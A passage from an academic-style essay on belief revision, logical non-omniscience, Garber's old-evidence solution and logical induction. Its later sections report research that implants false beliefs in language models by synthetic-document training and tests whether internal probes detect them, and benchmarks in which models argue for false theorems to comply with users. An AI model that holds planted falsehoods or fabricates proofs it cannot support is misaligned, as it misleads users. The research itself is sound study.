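An obvious worry is that this still requires a limited form of omniscience, since an agent must be certain of anything true in all their personally possible worlds. Pettigrew replies that this is not too demanding, because nobody can rule out every world where a claim is false without realising it. The reply works only if the worlds have very little logical structure. Suppose Clara has ruled out the worlds where E is false and those where "if E then W" is false, but hasn't put the two together. If her worlds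 obey modus ponens, W is true in all the remaining worlds, but she hasn't realised it. To avoid this, Pettigrew needs worlds where both premises are true but W is not, and he says that his worlds resemble Priest's open worlds.

### Treating entailments as atoms

Garber reached a different solution in 1983 while studying a problem about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained the shift. Let T be Einstein's theory and M the claim that Mercury's orbit shifts by the observed amount. Einstein was already certain of M, so Pr(M) = 1, and conditioning on M could not raise his confidence in T. Clark Glymour concluded that Bayesians can't explain how old evidence supports a new theory.

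Garber's answer was that Einstein had learned something else, namely that T entails M. A logically omniscient scientist could never discover this. Garber therefore treats "T entails M" as an atomic sentence, with no internal structure as far as the probabilities are concerned. He adds one requirement to give the sentence something of its usual meaning:

Pr(T and M and "T entails M") = Pr(T and "T entails M")

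Anyone who is sure of T and sure that T entails M must be sure of M. Garber proves that a scientist can meet this requirement and still be unsure about almost every entailment. In his numerical example, M is certain and the other credences are as follows.

| | T entails M | T does not entail M |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The scientist starts with a credence of 0.4 in T. When he learns that T entails M, he keeps only the first column, and his credence in T rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. But as long as no cell is 0 or 1, the same starting credences of 0.4 in T and 0.4 in the entailment are compatible with any result between 0 and 1. For example, if the top left cell were 0.1 and the top right and bottom left cells were 0.3 each, his credence in T would fall to 0.25. Garber has shown that discovering an entailment can support a theory, but has not shown when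 it should.

Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches of this kind can't solve the problem of old evidence, and that classical Bayesians already had a straightforward solution. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that later versions, which replace entailment with weaker kinds of explanation, are unsound or under-motivated. Neither criticism prevents Clara from using the device. She can be certain of A and have a credence of only 0.01 in "A entails C". If she comes to accept the entailment, Garber's requirement makes her accept C. This gives her a connection she lacked in AGM, where E and C were unrelated atoms, although the modeller still has to add that C refutes E.

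In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed limiting the sentences a reasoner can use. As Pettigrew describes such approaches, a person reasons at any given time entirely within a restricted language. If Clara's language contains A, E, C and R but none of the intermediate lines of the sum, she can't carry out the proof of C within it, so she can be sure of A and doubt C. Adding those lines makes the proof available. This fits her ignorance well, but whoever chooses the language also decides what she can't be expected to know.

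### Probability over impossible worlds

Personally possible worlds can be impossible ones, and several philosophers have proposed spreading probability over both kinds. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, shows how much this allows if the modeller admits every open world. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in "E and R", 0.6 in R and 0.5 in E, which no ordinary probability function permits, because a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts. Four worlds are enough to represent this:

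- weight 0.5 on a world where all three sentences are true
- weight 0.1 on a world where only "E and R" and R are true
- weight 0.3 on a world where only "E and R" is true
- weight 0.1 on a world where nothing is true

The same method works for any list of credences in countably many sentences. Elliott therefore complains that the probabilities add nothing, because a list of sentences with a number beside each would be simpler and contain the same information.

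Elliott also objects that, with open worlds, at least half the objects of Clara's credences would be things that no sentence could express. Probability theory normally requires that if a set of worlds has a probability, so does the set of all the other worlds. But no sentence is true at exactly the open worlds where E is not true. ¬E is not such a sentence, because some open worlds contain both E and ¬E and others contain neither. A modeller can avoid this problem by restricting the worlds, but Elliott argues that any sensible restriction makes "not" and "and" behave classically. The agent would then never miss any of a large class of logical consequences. Elliott is inclined to keep ordinary probability and accept that it idealises.

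His restriction does little harm in Clara's case. E breaks no rule for "not" or "and", so false arithmetic can hold in worlds that obey both rules. Clara can therefore be unsure about fifth powers, though she will still, unrealistically, know everything that truth tables can settle.

### Checking the sum

Suppose Clara's credence in E is 0.95 when her friend asks her to check the equation. She notices at once that the equation, if true, would be an exception to E, so her credence in C can't be more than 0.05. Suppose it is 0.01.

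She starts with the last digits. The fifth power of a whole number ends in the same digit as the number itself, so the total on the left ends in the last digit of 7 + 4 + 0 + 3 = 14, and 144⁵ ends in 4. They agree. They had to agree if C is true, and she thinks a false equation would pass this check one time in ten. The surviving weight is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, so her new credence in E is

(0.95 × 0.1) / 0.109 ≈ 0.87

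Next she works out the last three digits of each power, keeping only the last three digits at each multiplication. The four powers end in 907, 424, 000 and 893, which add up to 2,224, and 144⁵ ends in 224. If only one false equation in a thousand would match in its last three digits, her credence in E falls to 0.09. Finally she does the whole sum.

| Worlds | Before | Last digit agrees | Last three digits agree | Whole sum agrees |
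|---|---|---|---|---|
| C true, E false | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| C false, E true | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C false, E false | 0.04 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0 |

Only the worlds in the first row get this piece of arithmetic right, and Clara began with 99% of her weight on the others.

The numbers depend on several assumptions, above all Clara's starting credence in C. If it had been 0.0001, her credence in E would still have been 0.86 after the three-digit check. The rates of one in ten and one in a thousand come from treating the digits of a false equation as random, and they are the same whether or not E is true. They suit a careless misprint but not a practical joke, since a joker would have made sure that the last digits matched. If Clara suspected a joke, the first two checks should hardly have changed her credences. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*,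 builds a general model of fair bets on unproven statements, and accepts that probabilities attached to incomplete proofs would be partly subjective.

Working out how her other beliefs change also requires assumptions. If her credence in rain is 0.9 in each of the three groups of worlds, it stays at 0.9 after both checks. Let W be the claim that searching for four such powers would waste time. Suppose her credence in W is 1 given that E is true and 0.2 given that E is false. Her credence in W then falls from 0.96 to 0.27 after the three-digit check, and to 0.2 after she checks the whole sum.

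Clara may never have thought about last digits before, in which case she had no earlier credence to condition on. Pettigrew's rule for such cases, superconditioning, requires that a single assignment of weights to worlds fit both her credences before the check and the credences she plans to have after each possible result. If she breaks the rule, a bookmaker can offer her bets before and after the check that together lose her money in every world she considers possible. But the rule leaves her a lot of freedom. Her starting credences also fit weights on which the last digits agree in every E-world and in no world where E and C are both false. Those weights are coherent, though they reflect a strange view of last digits, and with them passing the first check would raise her credence in E to 0.99.

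Coherence also doesn't require Clara to do the sum. Pettigrew's answer to lazy reasoners uses I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information. Suppose Clara can pay £80 for a bet that pays £100 if E is true. At a credence of 0.95, she expects to gain £15. If she does the sum first, she has a 1% chance of discovering that C is true and saving her £80, so the sum is worth 80p to her. She should do it if she values the time and effort it takes at less than that. On this view, she is required to notice that C contradicts E because doing so takes almost no effort, and Pettigrew needs no fixed line between obvious and remote consequences.

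This is an attractive account of when to think harder, but it depends on her own credences. If she had started with a credence of 0.0001 in C, the sum would have been worth less than a penny. The account can also excuse people with nothing at stake from thinking harder, unless, as Pettigrew suggests, they value accuracy for its own sake.

### When a proof turns out to be flawed

Conditioning cannot change a credence of 0 or 1. If the mathematicians of 1879 had conditioned on the four-colour theorem (F) itself, nothing Heawood found could have lowered their credence in it. But they had learned only that Kempe had published an argument and that competent readers had found no mistake in it. These facts are contingent, as is the fact that Heawood reported a mistake in 1890 and others agreed with him.

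Suppose a mathematician starts with a credence of 0.7 in F, because nobody has found a map that needs five colours. He thinks that if F is true, there is a 40% chance that somebody will soon publish a sound proof. Whether or not F is true, there is a 5% chance that somebody will publish a convincing but flawed one. When Kempe's proof appears, his credence becomes

(0.7 × 0.45) / (0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

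After Heawood's report, only the chance of a flawed proof matters. That chance is the same whether or not the theorem is true, so his credence returns to exactly 0.7. He neither comes to believe that F is false nor doubts an axiom. If he had thought a convincing mistake more likely when the theorem is true, perhaps because people find it easier to argue for truths, he would have ended above 0.7. Heawood also used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough, which ruled out maps that need six or more and was a reason to end slightly higher.

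Impossible worlds are still needed when the evidence is contingent, because the mathematician's 0.3 for "F is false" has to go to worlds where F fails, and none of those are possible. But contingent evidence does let him withdraw a conclusion later. Clara can do the same if she conditions on "my sum came out equal" instead of on C. If she thinks that one false equation in a million would appear to balance because of a slip, she ends with a credence of about 0.0001 in E. If a friend then finds a slip in her working, her credence in E can rise again.

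### Prices in a market for theorems

In these examples, the reasoner chooses the starting probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues look for a general method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving those probabilities over time. They imagine a stock market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share in p is worth $1 if p is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 95 cents for a share in E represents a credence of 0.95 in E. Meanwhile, a slow program prints theorems one by one.

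Traders try to profit from bad prices. Suppose the program has printed "E and C are not both true", and the prices are 95 cents for E and 20 cents for C. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.15 and will never owe more than $1. If the trader repeats the deal every day at these prices, the profits grow without limit.

The market values shares in unsettled sentences in every world that respects "not", "and" and "or" and makes all the printed theorems true. Until the program has printed enough to refute E, some of these worlds make E true, so they are impossible worlds. A trader exploits the market if its losses in these worlds never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader can exploit it using a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial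 time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days). The criterion is weaker than the old betting argument, which required Clara to be safe even from bookmakers with unlimited knowledge of mathematics.

An algorithm for setting the prices works roughly like this each day:

1. It takes a list of traders, which gets longer every day, and combines their orders into those of one "supertrader". Each trader has a limited budget, so that a bad one can't cancel out the gains of a good one.
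2. It looks for prices at which the supertrader doesn't want to trade. If the supertrader would buy E at 60 cents and sell it at 70, there is a price in between at which it would do neither, because the rules of the market make its orders change continuously with the prices. A theorem of Brouwer's, from his work in topology, guarantees that suitable prices exist for many sentences at once.
3. It publishes a close approximation to those prices as the day's credences.

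Since the supertrader can hardly ever profit, neither can any trader in it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove from the criterion that every price approaches a limit. In the limit, theorems cost $1, refutable claims cost nothing, and a claim never costs more than anything it implies. They also prove that if a computer can quickly generate a series of theorems, the market comes to give them high prices even when the program takes far longer to find their proofs. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also emphasise that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning.

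The market can price claims that its axioms don't settle. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only on proof would be pricing provability. Contracts on the continuum hypothesis and its negation would then both be worthless, if set theory is consistent. In a logical inductor, however, their prices add up to $1 in the limit.

Haim Gaifman suggested in 1964 that someone who keeps checking instances of a general claim and finds no exceptions should approach certainty about it. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can always do this and also be consistent in the limit. Caution was also the better policy for E, even after two centuries without a known exception.

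However, the criterion guarantees nothing about Clara's evening with the equation. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. The market could therefore price both E and C at $1 for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical, that the known bounds on how fast it improves are poor, and that it can't decide which questions are worth thinking about. The theory also doesn't cover how to recover from a proof that everyone wrongly accepted, such as Kempe's, because the program prints only genuine theorems.

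### Where degrees of belief do better

The first of the five tests is whether someone can hold a false mathematical belief without believing everything. Passing it depends on which worlds the model includes, not on whether belief comes in degrees. Ordinary probability fails the test, while all-or-nothing belief passes once the model includes suitable impossible worlds. Degrees of belief also do little to preserve unrelated beliefs. Clara keeps her confidence in the rain because her starting weights make it independent of the Euler claim, and a suitable plausibility order would preserve it in much the same way.

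Degrees of belief handle withdrawing beliefs and dropping what rested on them better than all-or-nothing belief with the same worlds. Suppose Clara has a credence of 0.8 that Euler had proved his full conjecture, G. If he hadn't, she has a credence of 0.75 in E and 0.25 in G. Overall, her credence is 0.95 in E and 0.85 in G. When she learns that he had no proof, these fall to 0.75 and 0.25. If someone she fully trusts then tells her, wrongly, that E has been proved, her credence in G rises only to 0.25/0.75, or one third. In AGM, Recovery forced her to believe G again, and adding impossible worlds didn't change that. Conditioning avoids this because her credences still take into account the news that Euler had no proof. Belief bases and records of reasons avoid it too, but they can't represent partial doubt.

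Withdrawing a law of logic is harder, because Clara can doubt "p or ¬p" only if it fails in some of her worlds. Pettigrew reports that Robbie Williams has applied Hacking's idea to people who are unsure which logic is correct but know what follows in each logic. On this approach, Brouwer could have divided his credence between classical and non-classical worlds before he made up his mind.

Degrees of belief also change the fifth test, logical competence. In all-or-nothing models, anyone who accepts every obvious step must accept the conclusion of any proof, however long. With probabilities, doubts add up, so Clara can be competent at every step without being omniscient. If an argument starts from certain premises and she has a doubt of 0.001 about each step, her doubt about the conclusion can be as large as 0.001 times the number of steps. For the 23 steps of her sum, this is 0.023, so she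 must be at least 97.7% sure of C. For a proof with 1,000 steps, it is 1, so she needn't have any confidence in the conclusion.

This explains uncertainty about very long proofs better than it explains Clara's mistake. Her ignorance comes mainly from not having looked at the steps of the sum. To be certain of A and have a credence of only 0.01 in C, she would have to doubt the steps by an average of at least 4% each, and nobody who looked at 27 × 27 = 729 would doubt it that much.

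Because doubt accumulates, someone can also believe several claims without believing their conjunction. Suppose that believing a claim means having a credence above 0.9 in it. If Clara has a credence of 0.95 in each of three unrelated claims, she believes all three, but her credence in their conjunction is only 0.86. She therefore doesn't believe the conjunction, although it obviously follows from her beliefs.

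## Reasoning systems that hold mathematically false beliefs

Computer programs can also be wrong about fifth powers, and the effect of the mistake depends on the kind of program. A theorem prover checks or derives conclusions from stored axioms by exact rules, so it is close to AGM's ideal reasoner. A large language model learns from a huge number of examples how to continue text, and its mistakes look more like a person's.

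### When a system holds a belief

The proof assistant Lean lets a user declare any sentence as an axiom without checking whether it is true. If someone declares E, Lean accepts E as a premise in any proof, which is the only sense of holding E that matters for a prover.

A single assertion of E doesn't show that a language model believes it. It might assert E to a user who asks about Euler and deny it to one who asks about Lander and Parkin. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give two reasons to doubt that such models have beliefs of their own. A model trained on the writing of many people may simulate whichever author suits the context. Or it may be more like a database, which stores what people put into it and doesn't aim at truth. Developers later train most models to give truthful and consistent answers, which is some reason to speak of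 a model's own beliefs, but nobody knows how much difference this training makes.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose a practical standard. They implant a false claim in a model and measure how closely it behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, using three criteria:

- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in tasks that are only indirectly related to it.
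- **Robustness:** the model keeps the claim when someone challenges it or asks for careful reflection.
- **Internal representation:** the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

By the first criterion, a model that believes E should say that Euler was right and also advise against searching for four such powers. This fits Elga and Rayo's view that whether someone has a belief depends on their whole pattern of behaviour. By the second criterion, a real belief in mathematics only has to survive pressure that gives no reason to change one's mind. It can still give way to a good calculation, as Clara's belief in E did as soon as she had checked one equation.

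### One false axiom in a theorem prover

Suppose a Lean user declares E as an axiom by mistake. Lean's usual arithmetic already proves C, so its axioms are now an inconsistent belief base with classical consequence. Lean would accept proofs of "7 is even", Goldbach's conjecture and the negation of Goldbach's conjecture. The mistake could go unnoticed at first, because Lean doesn't list the consequences of its axioms unprompted. People could use E in sensible-looking proofs for years before anyone combined it with C. An automated proof search program is a bigger risk, since a contradiction gives it a short proof of any goal.

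The mistake is easy to correct once someone has found it. Lean can list the axioms that any proof relies on. If the user deletes E, every proof that used it, directly or through other theorems, stops working, and all the other proofs are unaffected. Truth maintenance systems similarly track what each belief depends on. The prover therefore handles the removal of E well, although a theorem with a second, unwritten proof is lost until somebody writes that proof down.

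A language model's usual failure is that changing one claim doesn't change the claims connected with it. A model that accepts both E and C doesn't go on to state that 7 is even.

### Editing one fact

To change a single fact in a trained model without retraining it, developers can adjust some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Hase and colleagues point out that this "model editing" is a form of belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. For example, if a developer edits a model to treat Obama and Trudeau as compatriots, it is unclear which country the model should assign them to.

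They generated an artificial dataset of simple sentences about people and things from Wikidata, in which some facts depended on others. For example, where someone studied made certain occupations more likely. They trained a small language model on these sentences. To get a clear standard, they also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data and used it to calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit.

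In one test, researchers changed the university where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The Bayesian model then changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model accepted the new university without changing her occupation. The table gives the results for all edits that should have changed a connected fact. An answer counts as right if it agrees with the Bayesian model.

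| Question | Right before the edit | Right after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The connected fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The first kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The second kind of fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits barely changed unrelated answers, but they didn't carry over to the consequences of the edited sentences. In Coates's case, the edit didn't even carry over to the new sentence with "is true" added. Revision over all open worlds has the same pattern, since giving up E leaves "E and R" in place. The language model had only 83 million parameters and hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

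Hase and colleagues set aside edits such as 2 + 2 = 5 and suggest in a footnote that perhaps no method of revision should have to handle them. Their Bayesian standard couldn't handle them anyway, because a reasoner whose logic includes arithmetic has no credences conditional on a claim that arithmetic refutes. But the same limitation applies to E, which people had good reason to believe. Correcting a mathematical error is also a different task from implanting one. Hase and colleagues complain that almost all tests of editing replace a truth with a falsehood, although earlier work had found it easier to insert falsehoods than to correct mistakes.

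### Implanting a falsehood more deeply

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. They stated the claim persuasively in the model's instructions, edited the model's weights with a standard technique, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted.

Some of the claims were plausible, and nine were "egregious". One of the nine was the mathematical claim that 2 + 2 has different results in different places and that π varies between 3.14 and 3.17.

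Training on documents made most claims spread widely. One false claim was that financial traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The trained model used this idea when asked to improve a trading program, and also to argue for psychology courses in a finance degree and to estimate the income of university programmes. Instructions spread the claims too, but editing the weights generally did not. However, Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from descriptions that already included implications of each claim, so the model may have read some of the consequences rather than inferring them.

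The trained models usually kept their false beliefs through a four-turn argument with another model, while models that had only received instructions often abandoned them. Beliefs in egregious claims were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

Divided belief states describe this well, because the task determines which information guides the model. Each part can be consistent, since gravity could have followed a different law. The same treatment wouldn't work directly for the claim about 2 + 2, because it is true in no possible world. A theorist would have to add impossible worlds or treat the model as mistaken about sentences.

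Evidence from the model's internal activity was also mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that activity to tell true statements from false ones. It classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, except for the most egregious. A stricter classifier, trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, detected all but the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues note that detection doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the invented documents may have left other traces in its activity.

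Clara could have corrected herself by calculating, but more thinking did little to correct these models. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and told it to look for contradictions. It changed its position on a claim during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In another test, they told trained models about facts that conflicted with an implanted claim. The models often replied that the matter needed "a nuanced understanding" and kept both the claim and the facts. A paraconsistent logic allows this, but leaves open Priest's question of why a reasoner should ever remove a belief. These were 2025 models, and Slocum and colleagues suspected that the models' training hadn't rewarded them for questioning their own beliefs.

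Outside evidence had more effect. When a staged web search returned the true account, the trained models often accepted it. When the search returned the false account, the original, untrained model accepted it to about the same extent. AGM's Success postulate likewise gives priority to new information whether or not it is true. A model like this would give up E if it found C online, and might equally give up C if it found a confident defence of Euler.

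Training on documents alone also affected unrelated answers. A model that had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS brought the drug up when a user asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in 40,000 ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting each document with a tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. The model gave one subject too much attention but didn't accept arbitrary claims, so this isn't explosion. Most theories of revision don't represent this kind of excess attention, though Özgün and Berto's conjecture about topics in working memory comes closest to doing so.

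A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), looked for a method between instructions and full training. It trained a model on invented documents, each paired with a prompt stating its false fact, so that the model would treat facts in the prompt more like facts learned in training. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary instructions but weaker under repeated challenge than those from training on a single fact. Such beliefs might be easier to withdraw, because a developer could delete the line from the prompt.

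### Proofs of false theorems

A model may argue for a false theorem just because a user asks it to. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 501 false but plausible statements, which a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked. One original problem was to find all functions with a certain property. The altered version was to prove that a nonzero function with that property exists, although none does.

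OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the eleven models but still offered proofs of 28.5% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.1%. GPT-5 made this error more often on harder problems. Among the problems that called for a proof, it offered proofs of 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original, and 47.2% when it couldn't.

Petrov and colleagues argue that this was compliance rather than belief. They took Qwen3-4B, a small model that had argued for 55.5% of the false statements, and asked it to prove the opposite of each one. It tried in 97.7% of cases. A model that argues for whichever side the user requests doesn't rely on either, so by the criteria above it believes neither. But the experiment tested only one weak model, and measured whether it attempted a disproof, not whether the disproof was any good. Asking DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem first also lowered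 its rate of arguing for false statements by 34.4 percentage points.

Newer models are much more reliable. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called BrokenArXiv, which since August 2026 has used claims that recent papers refute, including disproved conjectures. Each model is therefore in roughly the same position as a mathematician considering E in 1965. It is asked to try to prove the claim, and it can run calculations but can't go online.

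An answer scores three points for saying that the claim is false, two for admitting failure or openly proving something else, one for changing the claim without saying so, and none for claiming to have proved the original. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
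| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

In the August test, neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, ever claimed to have proved a false statement. Of Astra's 168 answers, 77 said that the claim was false and 91 said that the model couldn't find a proof. The comparison with BrokenMath isn't exact, because a request to "try to prove" a claim makes it easier to admit failure than a request to "prove" it.

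In the 91 answers, GPT-6 Astra refused the claims without recognising that they were false. This is especially interesting for belief revision because credibility-limited revision seemed to require an agent to recognise refutable claims immediately. AGM cannot represent such suspended judgement if arithmetic is part of Cn, but models with limited inference or intermediate credences can do so easily.

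However, BrokenArXiv measures how well models resist a falsehood. It doesn't establish what a model believed before it saw the claim, so it doesn't show how well models would correct a falsehood they already believed.

### Withdrawing a premise

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to testing AGM contraction. The experimenters told models to choose, from three candidates, the one with priority, or the one with the highest score if none had priority. The models read that candidate B had priority, and all of them chose B. The experimenters then withdrew the statement about priority and asked again. The correct answer was still B in the half of cases where B also had the highest score, and a different candidate in the other half.

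Ten open models averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. Brief written reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. The gap was similar on FOLIO, a set of logical inference problems, at 81.3% against 30.9%. On a set of short stories that require keeping track of changing facts, the models were more accurate when the answer should have stayed the same.

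Clara's evening plans have the same structure, because her broken computer gave her a second reason to do something else. Many of these models would apparently have dropped that conclusion along with E, but Doyle's program keeps it.

Park and colleagues, like AGM, distinguish withdrawing a statement from asserting its negation. Some models failed to do this when the experimenters withdrew one candidate's priority. A few responses compared only the other two candidates, as if losing priority meant being disqualified.

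Telling the models to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the unchanged answers by only 3.2 points on average, across five models and four sets of problems. Training them on examples helped much more, but the improvement only partly transferred to other kinds of problems. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the premises weren't mathematical. A mathematical version would be easy to build from the refuted 3SUM assumption. It would test which problems a model still labels as hard and whether other evidence supports each label.

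### Considering an action one will not take

In all these experiments the falsehood is a mistake or a trick. But Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a reasoning system may also need to suppose a mathematical falsehood deliberately. They discuss agents that are part of the world they reason about, and that may therefore know their own programs.

Suppose such an agent can take either $5 or $10. To choose, it has to work out what would happen if it took each. But its program is deterministic, so its output is a mathematical fact. If the output is 5, "the output is 10" is false in every possible world, just as E is. The agent still has to reason sensibly about taking the $10 to compare the two options.

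The obvious approach is to use proofs. Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it ends up with. The agent knows that U will equal A. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10. One would expect it to take $10, but consider this sentence:

J: if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

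1. Suppose J has a proof that the agent can find. The agent then takes $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The first half of J is therefore true. The second half is true as well, because A = 10 is false, and a classical conditional with a false "if" part is always true.
3. So if J has a proof, J is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever such axioms prove "if J has a proof, then J is true", they also prove J.
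5. So J does have a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes $5.

The agent hasn't believed anything false or made an error in logic. "If A = 10 then U = 0" is true for the same reason as "if E then 7 is even". Defenders of the vacuity view about counterpossibles can usually treat such conditionals as harmless, but this agent bases its choice on one and loses $5.

Degrees of belief help while the agent is unsure what it will do, because it can condition on A = 10 and expect to get $10. Once it is certain that it will take $5, A = 10 has probability zero, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Conditioning can also mislead the agent when the probability is very small but not zero. If the agent thinks it would take $10 only because of a hardware fault, it may expect the fault to cause other trouble as well, and so avoid the better option.

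Logical induction doesn't solve this problem, because its market corrects bad prices by paying out on results, and an action that the agent never takes has no results. Garrabrant described this in 2017 as one of two major obstacles to a decision theory based on logical inductors. One remedy is to make the agent act at random on rare occasions, so that it gets some evidence about every option. But a rare random act can have a different result from a settled policy, for example if other people adjust their behaviour to the policy.

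Using impossible worlds, the agent could look for the nearest world where its program outputs 10. If everything else stays the same, the agent gets $10 in that world and makes the right choice. But suppose an identical copy of the program faces the same choice in another room. In one impossible world both copies output 10, and in another only the first does, although both run the same calculation. If the payment depends on what both copies do, the agent has to know which of these worlds is nearer.
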